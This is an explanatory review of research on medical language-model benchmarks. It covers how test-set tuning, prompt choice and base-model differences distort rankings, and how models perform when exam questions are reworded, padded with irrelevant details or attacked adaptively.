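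They do make it less likely that selection alone has greatly changed the overall order of medical models. If all developers selected equally hard among versions of their models, their overstatements would roughly cancel out in the ranking. Rankings are distorted more when some developers select harder than others. If the errors in the versions' scores are independent, a developer who tries 100 versions gains about 1.5 points over an equally good rival who tries five. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, no earlier study had isolated what happens to rankings when every model is tuned on the test set.

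### Unequal test conditions

Comparisons can also mislead when models are not prepared for a test in the same way. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Meditron-70B, a medical model based on Meta's Llama-2-70B. Its developers fine-tuned it on MedMCQA and compared it with Clinical-Camel-70B, another medical model, which had not had that training, so the comparison could not show which model knew more medicine before the fine-tuning.

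Differences in prompts are less obvious, but a prompt that suits one model can lower another's score even when the medical content is identical. Jeong and colleagues searched for the best prompt for Clinical-Camel and for its starting model on a set of clinical questions. Apart from the worked examples, the two prompts differed mainly in their headings. One put asterisks around the word "Question" and an equals sign after it, while the other used hash signs and a colon.

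Tables that gather scores from developers' own papers combine many such differences. For *Questioning Our Questions*, Kim and Yoon (2025) collected published benchmark scores for 138 models. They wanted scores from tests without worked examples or instructions to reason step by step, and had to estimate the score where a developer had used other conditions. Even then, 42.4% of the medical scores they needed were missing. TachyHealth's copy of the Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard also mixes test conditions.

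Rankings can also make it hard to separate the effect of a developer's tuning method from that of the starting model. The top entry on Flower's leaderboard is the only one based on Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B, while the next four share a different starting model. The top entry has the lowest MedQA and MedMCQA scores of the five but leads on CareQA by more than nine points. Its first place may be due as much to its starting model, or to the choice of question sets, as to the team's training.

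### Medical models against their starting models

Jeong and colleagues tried to remove these problems by comparing ten medical language models directly with the models they were built from. The medical models had between 7 billion and 70 billion weights, and most had gone through continued pretraining on biomedical articles. The tests included eight sets of questions based on clinical notes and 13 sets of exam-type questions, among them MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and nine MMLU subjects.

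The researchers chose a prompt for each model separately by testing all 110 combinations of 11 prompt formats and ten sets of three worked examples on validation questions and keeping the best one. They repeated the comparison without worked examples, choosing only among the formats. They counted a win or a loss only when the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy excluded zero, and called every other result a tie.

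Finally, they fine-tuned both models in each pair on each set's training questions and compared them again. This is close to the equal-practice test that Zhang and colleagues recommend. The results below show how the medical model did against the other model in its pair.

| Test | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, no worked examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Exam questions, three worked examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
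| Clinical notes, no worked examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes, three worked examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Exam questions, both models fine-tuned | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes, both models fine-tuned | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

Without fine-tuning, medical models lost to the models they were built from more often than they won. BioMistral-7B was the only one that won more often than it lost on exam questions both with and without worked examples, but its accuracy was still fairly low.

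The researchers then showed how a less careful comparison could reverse the result. When they chose the prompt to suit only the medical model and counted any lead as a win, the medical models' win rate on exam questions without worked examples rose from 9.0% to 74.2%. Some of that increase comes from eliminating ties, since two equally good models would then each win about half the time. But changing only the prompt choice also had a large effect. With three worked examples and the statistical test still in place, choosing the prompt to suit only the medical model took Clinical-Camel from no wins and 36.4% losses to 54.5% wins and no losses.

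The results also depend on how the program reads answers. In the main results, models had to write out an answer that matched the key. When the researchers instead took the option letter with the highest probability, the medical models' loss rate on exam questions without worked examples fell from 34.8% to 14.6%. So many of the losses probably came from how the medical models gave their answers. The Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard also compares option probabilities, so it would miss much of this weakness.

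After fine-tuning, the medical models were only 1.6 points more accurate on exam questions, on average. Their earlier medical training seems to have given them a small head start in learning to answer these questions and almost none with clinical notes. To limit costs, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights in each language model. Full fine-tuning could give different results.

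These figures leave open whether training on exam questions helps on other tasks. Three of the ten models, all versions of Med42, had been trained on the exam sets, so Jeong and colleagues left them out of the exam comparisons but kept them for the clinical notes. Med42-v1-70B beat its starting model on six of the eight clinical-note sets and lost on none, but the starting model had not been trained to follow instructions, which probably exaggerated the lead. Med42-v2-70B, whose starting model had that training, won on one set and lost on two.

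### Tests outside the tuning data

Another way to check a medical model is to use material that its developers are unlikely to have trained it on. *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models* (Dorfner, Dada and colleagues, 2024) used multiple-choice case challenges, 347 from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and 140 from the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA). Some of the results follow, with the medical model's accuracy first in each pair.

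| Medical model | General-purpose model | NEJM cases | JAMA cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 30.0% / 64.3% | 17.9% / 57.1% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 74.1% / 74.6% | 66.4% / 65.0% |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 37.2% / 46.4% | 27.9% / 52.1% |
| Med42-70B | Llama-2-70b-chat | 56.5% / 43.5% | 52.9% / 45.7% |

When Dorfner and colleagues wrote their paper, the two OpenBioLLM models had the best reported scores on USMLE questions. Ankit Pal, one of the makers of the Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard, co-developed both models. The larger model roughly matched its general-purpose counterpart on the new cases, but the smaller one scored 34 points below its counterpart on the NEJM cases.

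Gaps in OpenBioLLM-8B's medical knowledge probably don't explain all 34 of those points. The model scored 17.9% on JAMA's cases, which normally have four options, so it did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. The program may not have been able to read many of its answers, as with the Qwen model that Taveekitworachai and colleagues tested.

Some of the pairs are also mismatched. Dorfner and colleagues treat Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as BioMistral's starting model, but Jeong and colleagues list the older and weaker v0.1. BioMistral did not lose to v0.1 on any of the exam sets. A comparison with v0.2 shows which model a hospital would be better off using, but it doesn't show that medical training made BioMistral worse.

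Dorfner and colleagues suggest overfitting and the loss of general abilities during medical training as possible causes of the poor results. They also mention that developers may have favoured versions that did well on USMLE questions or MMLU. They did not test these explanations separately. A peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating the effectiveness of biomedical fine-tuning for large language models* (2025), kept the main figures and added that the medical models were more prone to making things up.

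In *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?*, Dada, Koraş and colleagues (2024) tested models on more practical work. Their benchmark, CLUE, has six tasks, including summarising patients' questions, finding information in long records and assigning billing codes to diagnoses. Nine of the 12 medical models did worse than the models they were built from. The table compares point changes on exam questions, as reported elsewhere, with point changes on CLUE.

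| Medical model | Exam questions | CLUE, shorter texts | CLUE, long documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B | +6.07 | −7.08 | not tested |
| BioMistral-7B | +4.13 | +0.26 | +0.71 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | −0.63 | −15.17 | −13.54 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | +1.46 | −4.78 | −10.45 |
| Llama3-Med42-70B | +2.80 | −7.57 | −15.14 |

One of the tests asked for information missing from a patient's record, and the model had to recognise that it was missing instead of inventing an answer. On this test, Llama3-Med42-70B scored 79 points lower than the model it was trained from. Models that did badly on CLUE also repeated themselves endlessly or ignored the required answer format.

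This is good evidence that a gain on exam questions need not carry over to clinical documents, but it is weaker evidence of overfitting. Summarising a record differs from answering a MedQA question, so a model could have learned real medicine from its exam training and still become worse at handling documents. The exam gains were also measured in other tests, possibly under different conditions. For one task, Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote the questions and reference answers, and part of the score depended on matching the wording of those answers, which may have favoured this model over the medical models made from it.

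The CLUE and journal-case studies share two authors and some of the same tests, so their results are not fully independent. The models are also old. Most are based on Llama 2, Llama 3 or early versions of Mistral, so the results may not hold for medical models made in 2026.

### What rank still reveals about clinical performance

Medical Economics (2026) reported in June that the best model on BRIDGE, the large benchmark of clinical text tasks, scored 44.8% there and as high as 92 on medical exams. The BRIDGE tasks may be harder, so the gap alone does not show that the exam score is inflated. For a ranking, it matters more whether the models that do best on exams also do best in clinical work.

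Kim and Yoon gathered 702 results from 168 published studies, covering 85 language models and 195 clinical tasks. They compared the models' order on each task with their order on MedQA. The average rank correlation was 0.59, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. About three quarters of model pairs were in the same order on the clinical task as on MedQA.

MedQA's rank correlation was higher for some kinds of work than for others:

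| Clinical task | Rank correlation with MedQA |
|---|---|
| Recommending treatment | 0.80 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.70 |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 |
| Answering patients' questions | 0.52 |
| Overall patient management | 0.48 |
| Extracting information from text | 0.28 |

The treatment figure comes from only five tasks. But the low correlation for extracting information fits the results of CLUE, where models with better exam scores often did worse on clinical documents.

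The overall correlation of 0.59 probably makes MedQA look more useful than it is. About two thirds of the "clinical" results came from multiple-choice questions, some of them from board exams, so they partly measured the same skill as MedQA. Each task compared fewer than four models on average, which makes the individual correlations very noisy. Kim and Yoon also filled in many missing benchmark scores with statistical estimates.

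Much of the correlation between MedQA scores and clinical performance may also have little to do with medicine. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had a correlation of 0.54 with clinical performance, and scores on HumanEval, a programming test, had a correlation of 0.52. MedQA predicted clinical results only slightly better than those two tests, and generally stronger models tend to do better at everything. Models fine-tuned for medicine did not do substantially better in the clinical studies than general-purpose models of similar size. Kim and Yoon suggest overfitting to exam-style training data may be one reason.

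The models in the synthesis also ranged from ones with seven billion parameters to GPT-4o. Across that range, a MedQA score can help tell a strong model from a weak one, especially for diagnosis, but a half-point difference gives little reason to prefer one model over another.

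## What happens to scores when medical questions are altered?

A model may do well on exams and badly on clinical tasks because the clinical tasks are harder. Altering the exam questions allows a closer comparison, because the patient and the disease stay the same. But alterations test different things, so the meaning of a wrong answer depends on what the researcher changed.

Here is an invented question: *A 45-year-old woman has felt tired and cold for six months and has gained weight. Blood tests show a high level of thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) and a low level of thyroxine (T4). Which drug should she take? (A) levothyroxine (B) propranolol (C) methimazole (D) prednisone.* Her thyroid is underactive, so the answer is A, which replaces the missing hormone. Researchers could alter this question in five main ways:

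| What changes | The thyroid question afterwards | What a competent doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| Surface form | "45F, 6 mo tired, cold, wt gain. TSH high, T4 low. Which drug?", with the same options | Gives the same answer |
| Irrelevant additions | The original plus "She recently repainted her kitchen" | Ignores the kitchen and gives the same answer |
| Set of options | "None of the other answers" replaces levothyroxine | Rejects the other three drugs and picks the new option |
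| Removal of the options | The original without A to D | Names levothyroxine |
| Adaptive attack | A program tries one change after another until the model makes a mistake | Answers every version correctly |

### New wording

A doctor who can treat a patient described in an exam question can also treat her from a colleague's shorthand. A model that answers the original question correctly but fails on the shorthand version may have relied on memorized exam phrasing, or it may be worse at reading shorthand. Replacing generic drug names with brand names is the same kind of alteration.

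Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, tested nine models on 512 diagnostic cases from MedQA, with the answer options removed. They also tested the models on three altered versions of the cases. In the first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the exam prose in a looser, more spoken style, with hesitations, synonyms and converted units. In the second, a program replaced words with abbreviations, such as "pt" for "patient". The third kept the original text and added ten irrelevant sentences. Each model answered every version three times, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the answers with the key. The last three columns show each model's drop in percentage points. A negative number means the model did better on the altered cases.

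| Model | Original accuracy | Rewritten | Abbreviated | Irrelevant sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.9% | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% | −0.1 | −0.2 | 2.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 62.6% | 2.1 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.0% | 2.7 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| MedGemma-27B | 58.7% | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.0% | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40.5% | 3.1 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.9% | 3.4 | 3.0 | 9.4 |
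| MedGemma-4B | 35.0% | −1.3 | 1.4 | 6.5 |

New wording lowered these models' scores by at most 3.6 points on the rewritten cases and 3.9 points on the abbreviated ones. Some of these small losses may be noise. The reported significance tests seem to treat three runs over the same 512 cases as 1,536 separate cases, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. But the tests also ignore the pairing between each altered case and its original, and using it would make them more sensitive.

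Mistakes in the altered cases could also explain some of the losses. One clinician compared 51 rewritten cases with their originals and judged all 51 equivalent. That is reassuring, but it is compatible with errors in up to about 6% of the cases, which could be enough to lower scores by two or three points. It is also unknown whether a second clinician would have agreed.

Cai and colleagues describe no such check for the abbreviations, and their program made some odd substitutions. For example, it replaced "temperature" with "tm", which might confuse a doctor too. The list the program used puts the frequency of that meaning in clinical notes below 3%.

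### Irrelevant additions

A doctor should see that a repainted kitchen has nothing to do with an underactive thyroid. A model that changes its answer because of the kitchen has trouble telling which facts matter. This is a real weakness because patients mention many things unrelated to their illness.

Irrelevant sentences did more damage than either change of wording for seven of the nine models. Llama 3.1 8B lost 9.4 points, about a quarter of its original score. But the added sentences also made the cases longer, and a longer text might be harder for a model whatever it contains. To separate the two explanations, Cai and colleagues replaced every character in the added sentences with a blank space. They ran this control and a few other variations on two of the models:

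| Version of the cases | Llama 3.1 8B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.9% | 40.5% |
| One irrelevant sentence | 35.4% | 38.8% |
| Five irrelevant sentences | 29.2% | 35.7% |
| Ten, scattered through the case | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| Ten, together in one block | 32.9% | 36.9% |
| Ten, replaced by blank spaces | 39.0% | 39.9% |

The blank spaces had almost no effect, so the content of the sentences seems to have caused the drop. This control is imperfect because many models process a long run of spaces as only a few tokens, so the blank version may have been shorter for the model than the version with sentences. However, length alone can't explain why the same ten sentences lowered scores less in a block than when scattered.

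For example, Llama 3.1 8B misdiagnosed a man whose kidneys failed two weeks after doctors passed a catheter into his heart. The added sentences mentioned that he had had granite countertops installed, and the model attributed the kidney failure to scleroderma, a disease that hardens the skin and can damage the kidneys. Its explanation was that granite contains silica and that silica exposure is a risk factor for scleroderma. That link is real, so the added detail had some medical content, but the model gave it far too much weight.

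A second clinician reviewed the added sentences for 51 cases and found none that should affect the diagnosis. As with the rewritten cases, the remaining 90% could still contain some errors.

The results of Cai and colleagues give little support to their suggestion that large drops might help to identify models that saw the test questions during training. The irrelevant sentences left all of the original wording in place, while the rewriting replaced much of it, so a model that had memorised the wording should usually have lost more from the rewriting. But Llama 3.1 8B lost almost three times as much from the irrelevant sentences, and MedGemma-4B lost 6.5 points from them and none from the rewriting. The simpler explanation is that the irrelevant sentences distracted the models, although interrupting a memorised text might also make it harder to recognise.

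### "None of the other answers"

In the third version of the thyroid question, "none of the other answers" is correct only because levothyroxine is missing. A model that chooses methimazole, which would make the woman's condition worse, may have learned to associate her symptoms with levothyroxine without learning why the other drugs are wrong. Or it may be able to rule out the other drugs but be unlikely to choose an unusual option.

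*None of the Others* (2025) proposed this alteration as a way to tell reasoning from memorisation. The new option is unrelated to the question in wording or meaning, so remembering the original answer doesn't help. According to the paper, exams often include this option and it tends to be wrong. A model that has learned to avoid it could score below chance.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the idea to MedQA. They sampled 100 questions, replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers", and had a clinician check whether that was now the right choice. It was for 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of these 68 questions, with a prompt to reason step by step. The paper's table gives these results:

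| Model | Original | Altered | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The paper's text and table give different losses for three of the models. The text gives 33.8 points for Claude, 36.8 for Gemini and 26.5 for GPT-4o. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* used the figures in the table, while Dolan (2025), in *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, used those in the text. The limits of the confidence intervals are all multiples of 1/74, so the researchers probably calculated them on 74 questions instead of 68. Neither problem changes the overall range of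 losses, but the order of the three models in the middle is uncertain.

DeepSeek-R1's drop is a net loss of only six questions, with an interval of 2.7 to 18.9 points. Bedi told Dolan that 68 questions from one exam "isn't the full picture of AI capabilities".

The weak point of Bedi and colleagues' study is their argument that a model that truly reasons should score the same on both versions because the clinical reasoning hasn't changed. The altered thyroid question is harder than the original. A model can answer the original if it knows that levothyroxine treats an underactive thyroid. To answer the altered one, it must also be sure that the other three drugs are unsuitable, and then trust that judgement over the usual expectation that an exam lists the right drug.

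People also find questions harder when "none of the above" is the correct answer. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites research by DiBattista and colleagues in which students averaged 61.4% on ordinary questions and 41.8% on these. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini lost less than the students' 20 points. The comparison is rough because the students took a different exam and started from a lower score, but their drop alone doesn't show that they had memorised the test.

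Tam and colleagues also ran a control that Bedi and colleagues did not. They gave 28 models MMLU questions in which "none of the above" replaced either the correct option or a wrong one. When it replaced the correct option, scores fell by 30% to 50%. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, went from 90.8% to 65.7%. When it replaced a wrong option, scores stayed close to the originals. So models have trouble choosing "none of the above" when it is correct, but its presence alone does not confuse them.

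Wording affects this reluctance. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model chose the correct option 13.4% of the time when it was worded "Answer not found" and 32.3% of the time when it was worded "None of the above".

Training can also make a model choose "none of the above" more often while barely changing its score on standard questions. Tam and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model on MMLU questions, some of which contained that phrase. The model's accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none of the above" was correct, but only from 63.2% to 63.6% on standard questions. The model also began to choose the phrase too often, and its accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when "none of the above" was offered but another option was correct. A model could therefore show a small drop on Bedi and colleagues' test because it tends to choose the new option, which is correct in all 68 altered questions.

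That might partly explain why DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did best. Both are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), reasoning models chose "none of the above" 55.8% of the time and other models 30.1%, though it was correct only 25% of the time. The reasoning models also more often treated the questions as tricks in their written reasoning. However, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose "none of the above" on only about 6% of the questions where another option was correct, so better reasoning probably accounts for some of the advantage too.

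Later tests showed the same weakness across more exams. A December 2025 study tested eight models on five sets of licensing-exam questions to check three common assumptions about such tests: that models apply knowledge instead of reciting it, answer consistently when the meaning stays the same, and can recognise when no answer is right. None of the assumptions held for all the models. Large models did better than small ones, which were prone to memorisation even when they had the knowledge, but all eight did badly when there was no right answer.

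### Harder options on Polish exams

Bedi and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or before. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) included newer ones in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*. They collected more than 38,000 five-option questions, some of them also in English, from exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians, and tested 21 models.

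The researchers altered the options in three ways. First, they replaced the correct option with a statement that none of the answers is correct. Second, they deleted options that combined other options, such as "answers C and D are correct", and asked the model to list every correct answer. Third, when a question gave a numbered list of statements and offered combinations of them as options, such as "1 and 3", the model had to list the true statements itself.

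The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, lost an average of 28.5 points on the English exams and 31.0 on the Polish ones. On the Polish final exam for medical graduates, it lost about 36 points when no answer was correct, 27 when it had to find every correct answer, and 21 when it had to list the true statements.

Part of this loss comes from harsher scoring. A model that guesses among five combinations is right 20% of the time. Picking out the true statements from a list of four allows 15 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 7% of the time. A model that identifies only two of three true statements gets no credit, although identifying those two might have been enough to eliminate the wrong combinations on the original question.

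Lasik and colleagues' test conditions also made "none is correct" harder to choose than in Bedi and colleagues' study. The models could generally answer only with a letter or number, so they could not reason in writing first. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 82.6% to 14.1% on the English version of the medical graduates' exam, which is below chance. In Bedi and colleagues' test, where it could reason step by step, it scored 42.6%. The questions were different, but the gap suggests that written reasoning helps a model choose "none is correct" when that is the right answer.

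By contrast, when no answer was correct, the score of MediPhi-Instruct, a small medically tuned model, rose from 33.5% to 61.0% on the Polish medical graduates' exam but fell from 63.5% to 20.1% on the English version. The model probably does not reason better about medicine in Polish, since it answered far fewer of the original questions correctly in that language. Lasik and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted to the "none" option. Whatever the cause, the Polish result shows that a model with poor medical knowledge can have a small drop, or even a gain, on altered questions.

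Memorised questions probably do not explain the large score drops on these exams. The researchers checked six of the models for contamination with a quiz that tests whether a model can recognise a question's original wording among paraphrases, using exams from 2015, 2020 and 2026. The contamination estimates were generally low and did not match the sizes of the drops. If the models had memorised old exams, the estimates should also have been much lower for 2026, but they were not. The quiz estimated 13.5% to 18% contamination for Llama-3.3-70B on the 2026 exam, even though the model came out before 2026, so estimates of that size may be mostly noise.

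The instructions in a prompt can affect scores more than any of these alterations. An earlier version of the benchmark included a sample answer in its prompt, which some models tended to copy. When Lasik and colleagues removed the sample and restricted the output, Meditron3-70B's average rose from 16.8% to 55.8% on the same questions. A score drop is therefore meaningful only if researchers test the model on the original and altered questions under conditions that suit it equally well.

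### No options at all

If a model picks levothyroxine from a list of answer options but can't name it when the options are removed, it depends on the answer format. But some exam questions make sense only with their options. For example, *Which of the following drugs is safe for this patient?* has many correct answers without the list, so failing to guess the one in the answer key reveals nothing about a model's knowledge.

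Lasik and colleagues tried to select only questions that could stand alone. But the medical experts who reviewed a sample of the answers marked the question itself as invalid in 167 of 1,200 cases. Some answers addressed a reasonable reading of the question that the exam writers had not intended.

Scoring is harder too, because a program cannot just compare answer letters. "Thyroxine replacement" should count as correct for the invented question, and "thyroid medication" probably should not. Lasik and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as the judge. On 743 answers that experts had also marked, the judge accepted 270 and the experts accepted 220, so the judge was somewhat lenient. Agreement between them was 0.65, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. A difference of a few points between two models could therefore come from the judge's mistakes.

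According to this judge, Qwen3.5-122B answered 63.1% of the open questions correctly, averaged over the exams. It averaged 75.1% on the full set of original questions. Because the selections of questions differed, the 12-point gap is only a rough indication of how much the options helped. The pattern is similar on MedQA, where DeepSeek-R1 got 92.6% of Bedi and colleagues' original questions right with options and 72.6% of Cai and colleagues' cases right without them, though again the questions differed.

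### Attacks that adapt to the model

The alterations described so far are fixed in advance. In an adaptive attack, a program alters a question, checks the model's answer and, if it is still correct, tries another alteration. A competent doctor should get every version right, provided the alterations are fair. If a model fails, the attack has found at least one way to mislead it, which is useful to know before a hospital relies on the model. But the failure doesn't show how often ordinary changes would mislead it.

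An early example is *MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-4 to rewrite 1,181 MedQA questions. GPT-4 could add details about the patient, such as income, habits or family background, that might mislead someone who reasons from stereotypes, but it had to leave the correct answer unchanged. It tried to mislead the tested model only on questions that model had first answered correctly. After each failed attempt, GPT-4 read the model's reasoning and its confidence in each option, then planned another, up to five attempts in all.

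The researchers tested seven target models, including four medically tuned ones chosen for their results on the Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard. Accuracy fell with repeated attempts to alter the questions, but by less each time. After five attempts, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had scores comparable to the human average of 76.6% on the USMLE. The researchers found BioMistral-7B surprisingly robust.

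In one successful attack, the patient was a six-year-old boy with sickle cell disease. GPT-4 added that his family was poor, used herbal remedies and came from a region where another blood disorder, haemoglobin C, is common. It also added a sibling with a third blood disorder. The model being tested then changed its answer to haemoglobin C. The details about poverty and herbs are irrelevant, but the family's origin and the sibling's illness are weak but real medical evidence. The attack therefore relied on more than stereotypes, although the blood test in the question still pointed to sickle cell disease.

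A model might also change its answer by chance, especially if it was unsure from the start. To test for this, Ness and colleagues wrote 30 control versions of an attacked question, with the same sentence structure but harmless details, such as making the boy's parents researchers. They then measured how much each version changed the probability of a correct answer. On the boy's question, none of the controls had as large an effect as the attack. In the other cases they examined, which their medical experts had picked as especially interesting, at least 10% of the controls did. So even a striking example of a successful attack may be partly due to chance.

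The most dramatic result comes from *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 100 MedQA questions that each of 16 models had answered correctly and altered them for up to five rounds to make the models fail. About 94% of the correct answers became wrong, a figure the paper calls a median in one place and a mean in another. The most resistant model, o4-mini, failed on 69% of its questions.

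The attacking program could combine six tools. For the thyroid question, it might first add that the woman's sister feels much better on methimazole. If the model still chose levothyroxine, the program could ask which drugs she should *not* take, and the model would have to list all three. It could also add more options, insert an irrelevant story, or replace levothyroxine with "none of the options are correct". Another tool could give the woman a body temperature of 48°C and add an option saying the text contains impossible information, which would then be the correct answer. The attack stopped at the model's first mistake.

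Asking for the wrong answers was the most effective alteration, making models fail 60% of the time on average. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that models match surface patterns instead of reasoning. The failures may also reflect the scoring, since a model that named only two of the three unsuitable drugs would be marked wrong.

The researchers also told the models that more than one option could be correct. This change alone lowered the median MedQA score from 86% to 80%, and the scores of Llama 4 Scout, MedGemma and Gemma 3 fell by more than 35%. The instruction may therefore have caused some of the later failures.

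### Why 94% is not a drop of 94 points

The 94% measures something different from Bedi and colleagues' 9 to 38 points or Cai and colleagues' 9.4, so comparing them doesn't show that models are far more fragile than the earlier studies found.

The 94% is a flip rate, while the other figures are score drops, in which newly correct answers offset some of the losses. The flip rate has no such offset because the attack starts only from correct answers. Some of those answers are also lucky guesses, which are easy to overturn. For example, a model that knows the answers to 60% of four-option questions and guesses the rest will score about 70%, so about one in seven of its correct answers will be a guess.

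Repeated attempts raise the flip rate much further. If each attempt has a probability q of producing a mistake, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in k attempts is:

flip rate = 1 − (1 − q)^k

Suppose a fixed alteration overturns 16.7% of a model's correct answers. Five independent alterations of the same strength would together overturn 60% of them. For five such attempts to overturn 94%, each would have to overturn about 43%. The real attempts were not independent or equally strong, because the program learned from the model's answers and combined more tools in later rounds. Still, the calculation shows how much of the 94% could come from the number of attempts.

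Random variation builds up in the same way. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, it will make at least one mistake in five tries 41% of the time, even if the question is never altered. MedFuzz used a setting that makes answers vary, so Ness and colleagues repeated the whole attack five times to try to average out the variation.

Flaws in the questions also accumulate when a question is altered repeatedly. Two physicians checked samples of Pan and colleagues' altered questions and judged 96% of the reversed questions, 97% of those with impossible values and 86% of those with extra options to be valid. Those rates are good for a single alteration, but if 5% of altered questions were flawed in a way that made a good answer count as wrong, a perfect model would fail on about 23% of questions over five rounds. Flawed questions would also be more common among the recorded failures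 than in the physicians' samples, because the attack keeps altering a question until an answer is marked wrong.

An adaptive attack can still help compare models when they face the same attacker under the same rules, although each model ends up answering different questions. To measure a drop comparable with those from fixed alterations, researchers could save the altered questions from attacks on one model, give them to a group of other models, and score every answer, including answers to questions those models originally got wrong.

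## Do medically tuned models lose more than the models they were built from?

A large drop on altered questions is weak evidence about a model's medical training, because the model it was built from may have the same weakness. Google made MedGemma-4B by tuning its general-purpose Gemma 3 model for medicine. When "None of the provided options" replaces the correct answer, MedGemma-4B's accuracy falls by 58.7 points, and Gemma-3-4B's falls by 40.6 points on the same questions. More than two thirds of MedGemma's drop was therefore probably there before the medical tuning. Only the remaining 18.1 points, the excess drop, can be an effect of that tuning.

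Comparing a medical model with an unrelated general-purpose model does not isolate the effect of medical tuning, because the two may also differ in size, age and training data. In tests by Cai and colleagues, MedGemma-27B lost 2.4 points when irrelevant sentences were added to the questions, a smaller drop than for six of the other eight models. Medical tuning may have helped, but Gemma 3 27B, the model it was built from, might have done just as well, and Cai and colleagues did not test it.

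Even comparing a tuned model with the exact model it was built from can't isolate the cause of an excess drop, because tuning can change a model's medical knowledge, its style of answering and its ability to follow unusual instructions all at once.

### Seven versions of each question

*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including three medically tuned models and the models they were built from. It gave each model seven versions of each of 3,154 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the six medical subjects of MMLU.

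One version is the original. Three others change only the presentation by moving the correct option to position D, replacing the letters with Roman numerals, or removing the letters so that the model writes out its chosen option. The last three change the task, so the model must pick out the three wrong options, recognise that "None of the provided options" is now correct, or answer without any options.

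For the open version, a language model tried to match each answer to one of the original options. A second model checked the answers that matched none.

The researchers then calculated two scores. If o* is the correct option, ô₁ to ô₇ are the model's seven answers to a question, and N is the number of questions:

ReAcc = (1/N) × (number of questions where ô₁ = ô₂ = … = ô₇ = o*)

ReCon = (1/N) × (number of questions where ô₁ = ô₂ = … = ô₇)

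ReAcc is the share of questions a model answers correctly in all seven versions. ReCon is the share on which it gives the same answer every time, right or wrong. Both measures are strict. A model with 90% accuracy on each version and independent errors would have a ReAcc of only 48% (0.9⁷). GPT-5-mini, the best model in the study, averaged 84.4% accuracy and had a ReAcc of 58.0%.

The table shows the three pairs, with the starting model first in each. All figures are averages over the three question sets.

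| Model | Mean accuracy, seven versions | ReAcc | ReCon | ReAcc without the "none" version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55.1% | 8.9% | 17.3% | 19.3% |
| Med42-8B | 58.0% | 12.9% | 19.2% | 29.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 57.1% | 14.8% | 20.0% | 25.8% |
| MediPhi | 54.9% | 11.6% | 15.8% | 27.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 48.6% | 6.3% | 9.2% | 20.8% |
| MedGemma-4B | 52.1% | 3.3% | 6.2% | 24.9% |

Measured by ReAcc, medical tuning helped one model and hurt two. MedGemma-4B had a lower ReAcc than Gemma even though its mean accuracy was higher. This can happen because ReAcc cannot exceed a model's accuracy on its worst version of the questions. MedGemma answered only 5.9% of the "none" questions correctly, so its ReAcc can be at most 5.9%, however well it does on the other six versions.

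Without that one version, all three tuned models have a higher ReAcc than their starting models, as the last column shows. Cocchieri and colleagues suggest that medical training may teach a model to assume that one of the listed answers must be right. MedGemma does seem to avoid the "none" option, since its score of 5.9% is far below the 25% expected from guessing. But Med42 scored about the same as its starting model on these questions (29.4% against 30.1%), so medical tuning doesn't always have this effect.

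### The drop for each alteration

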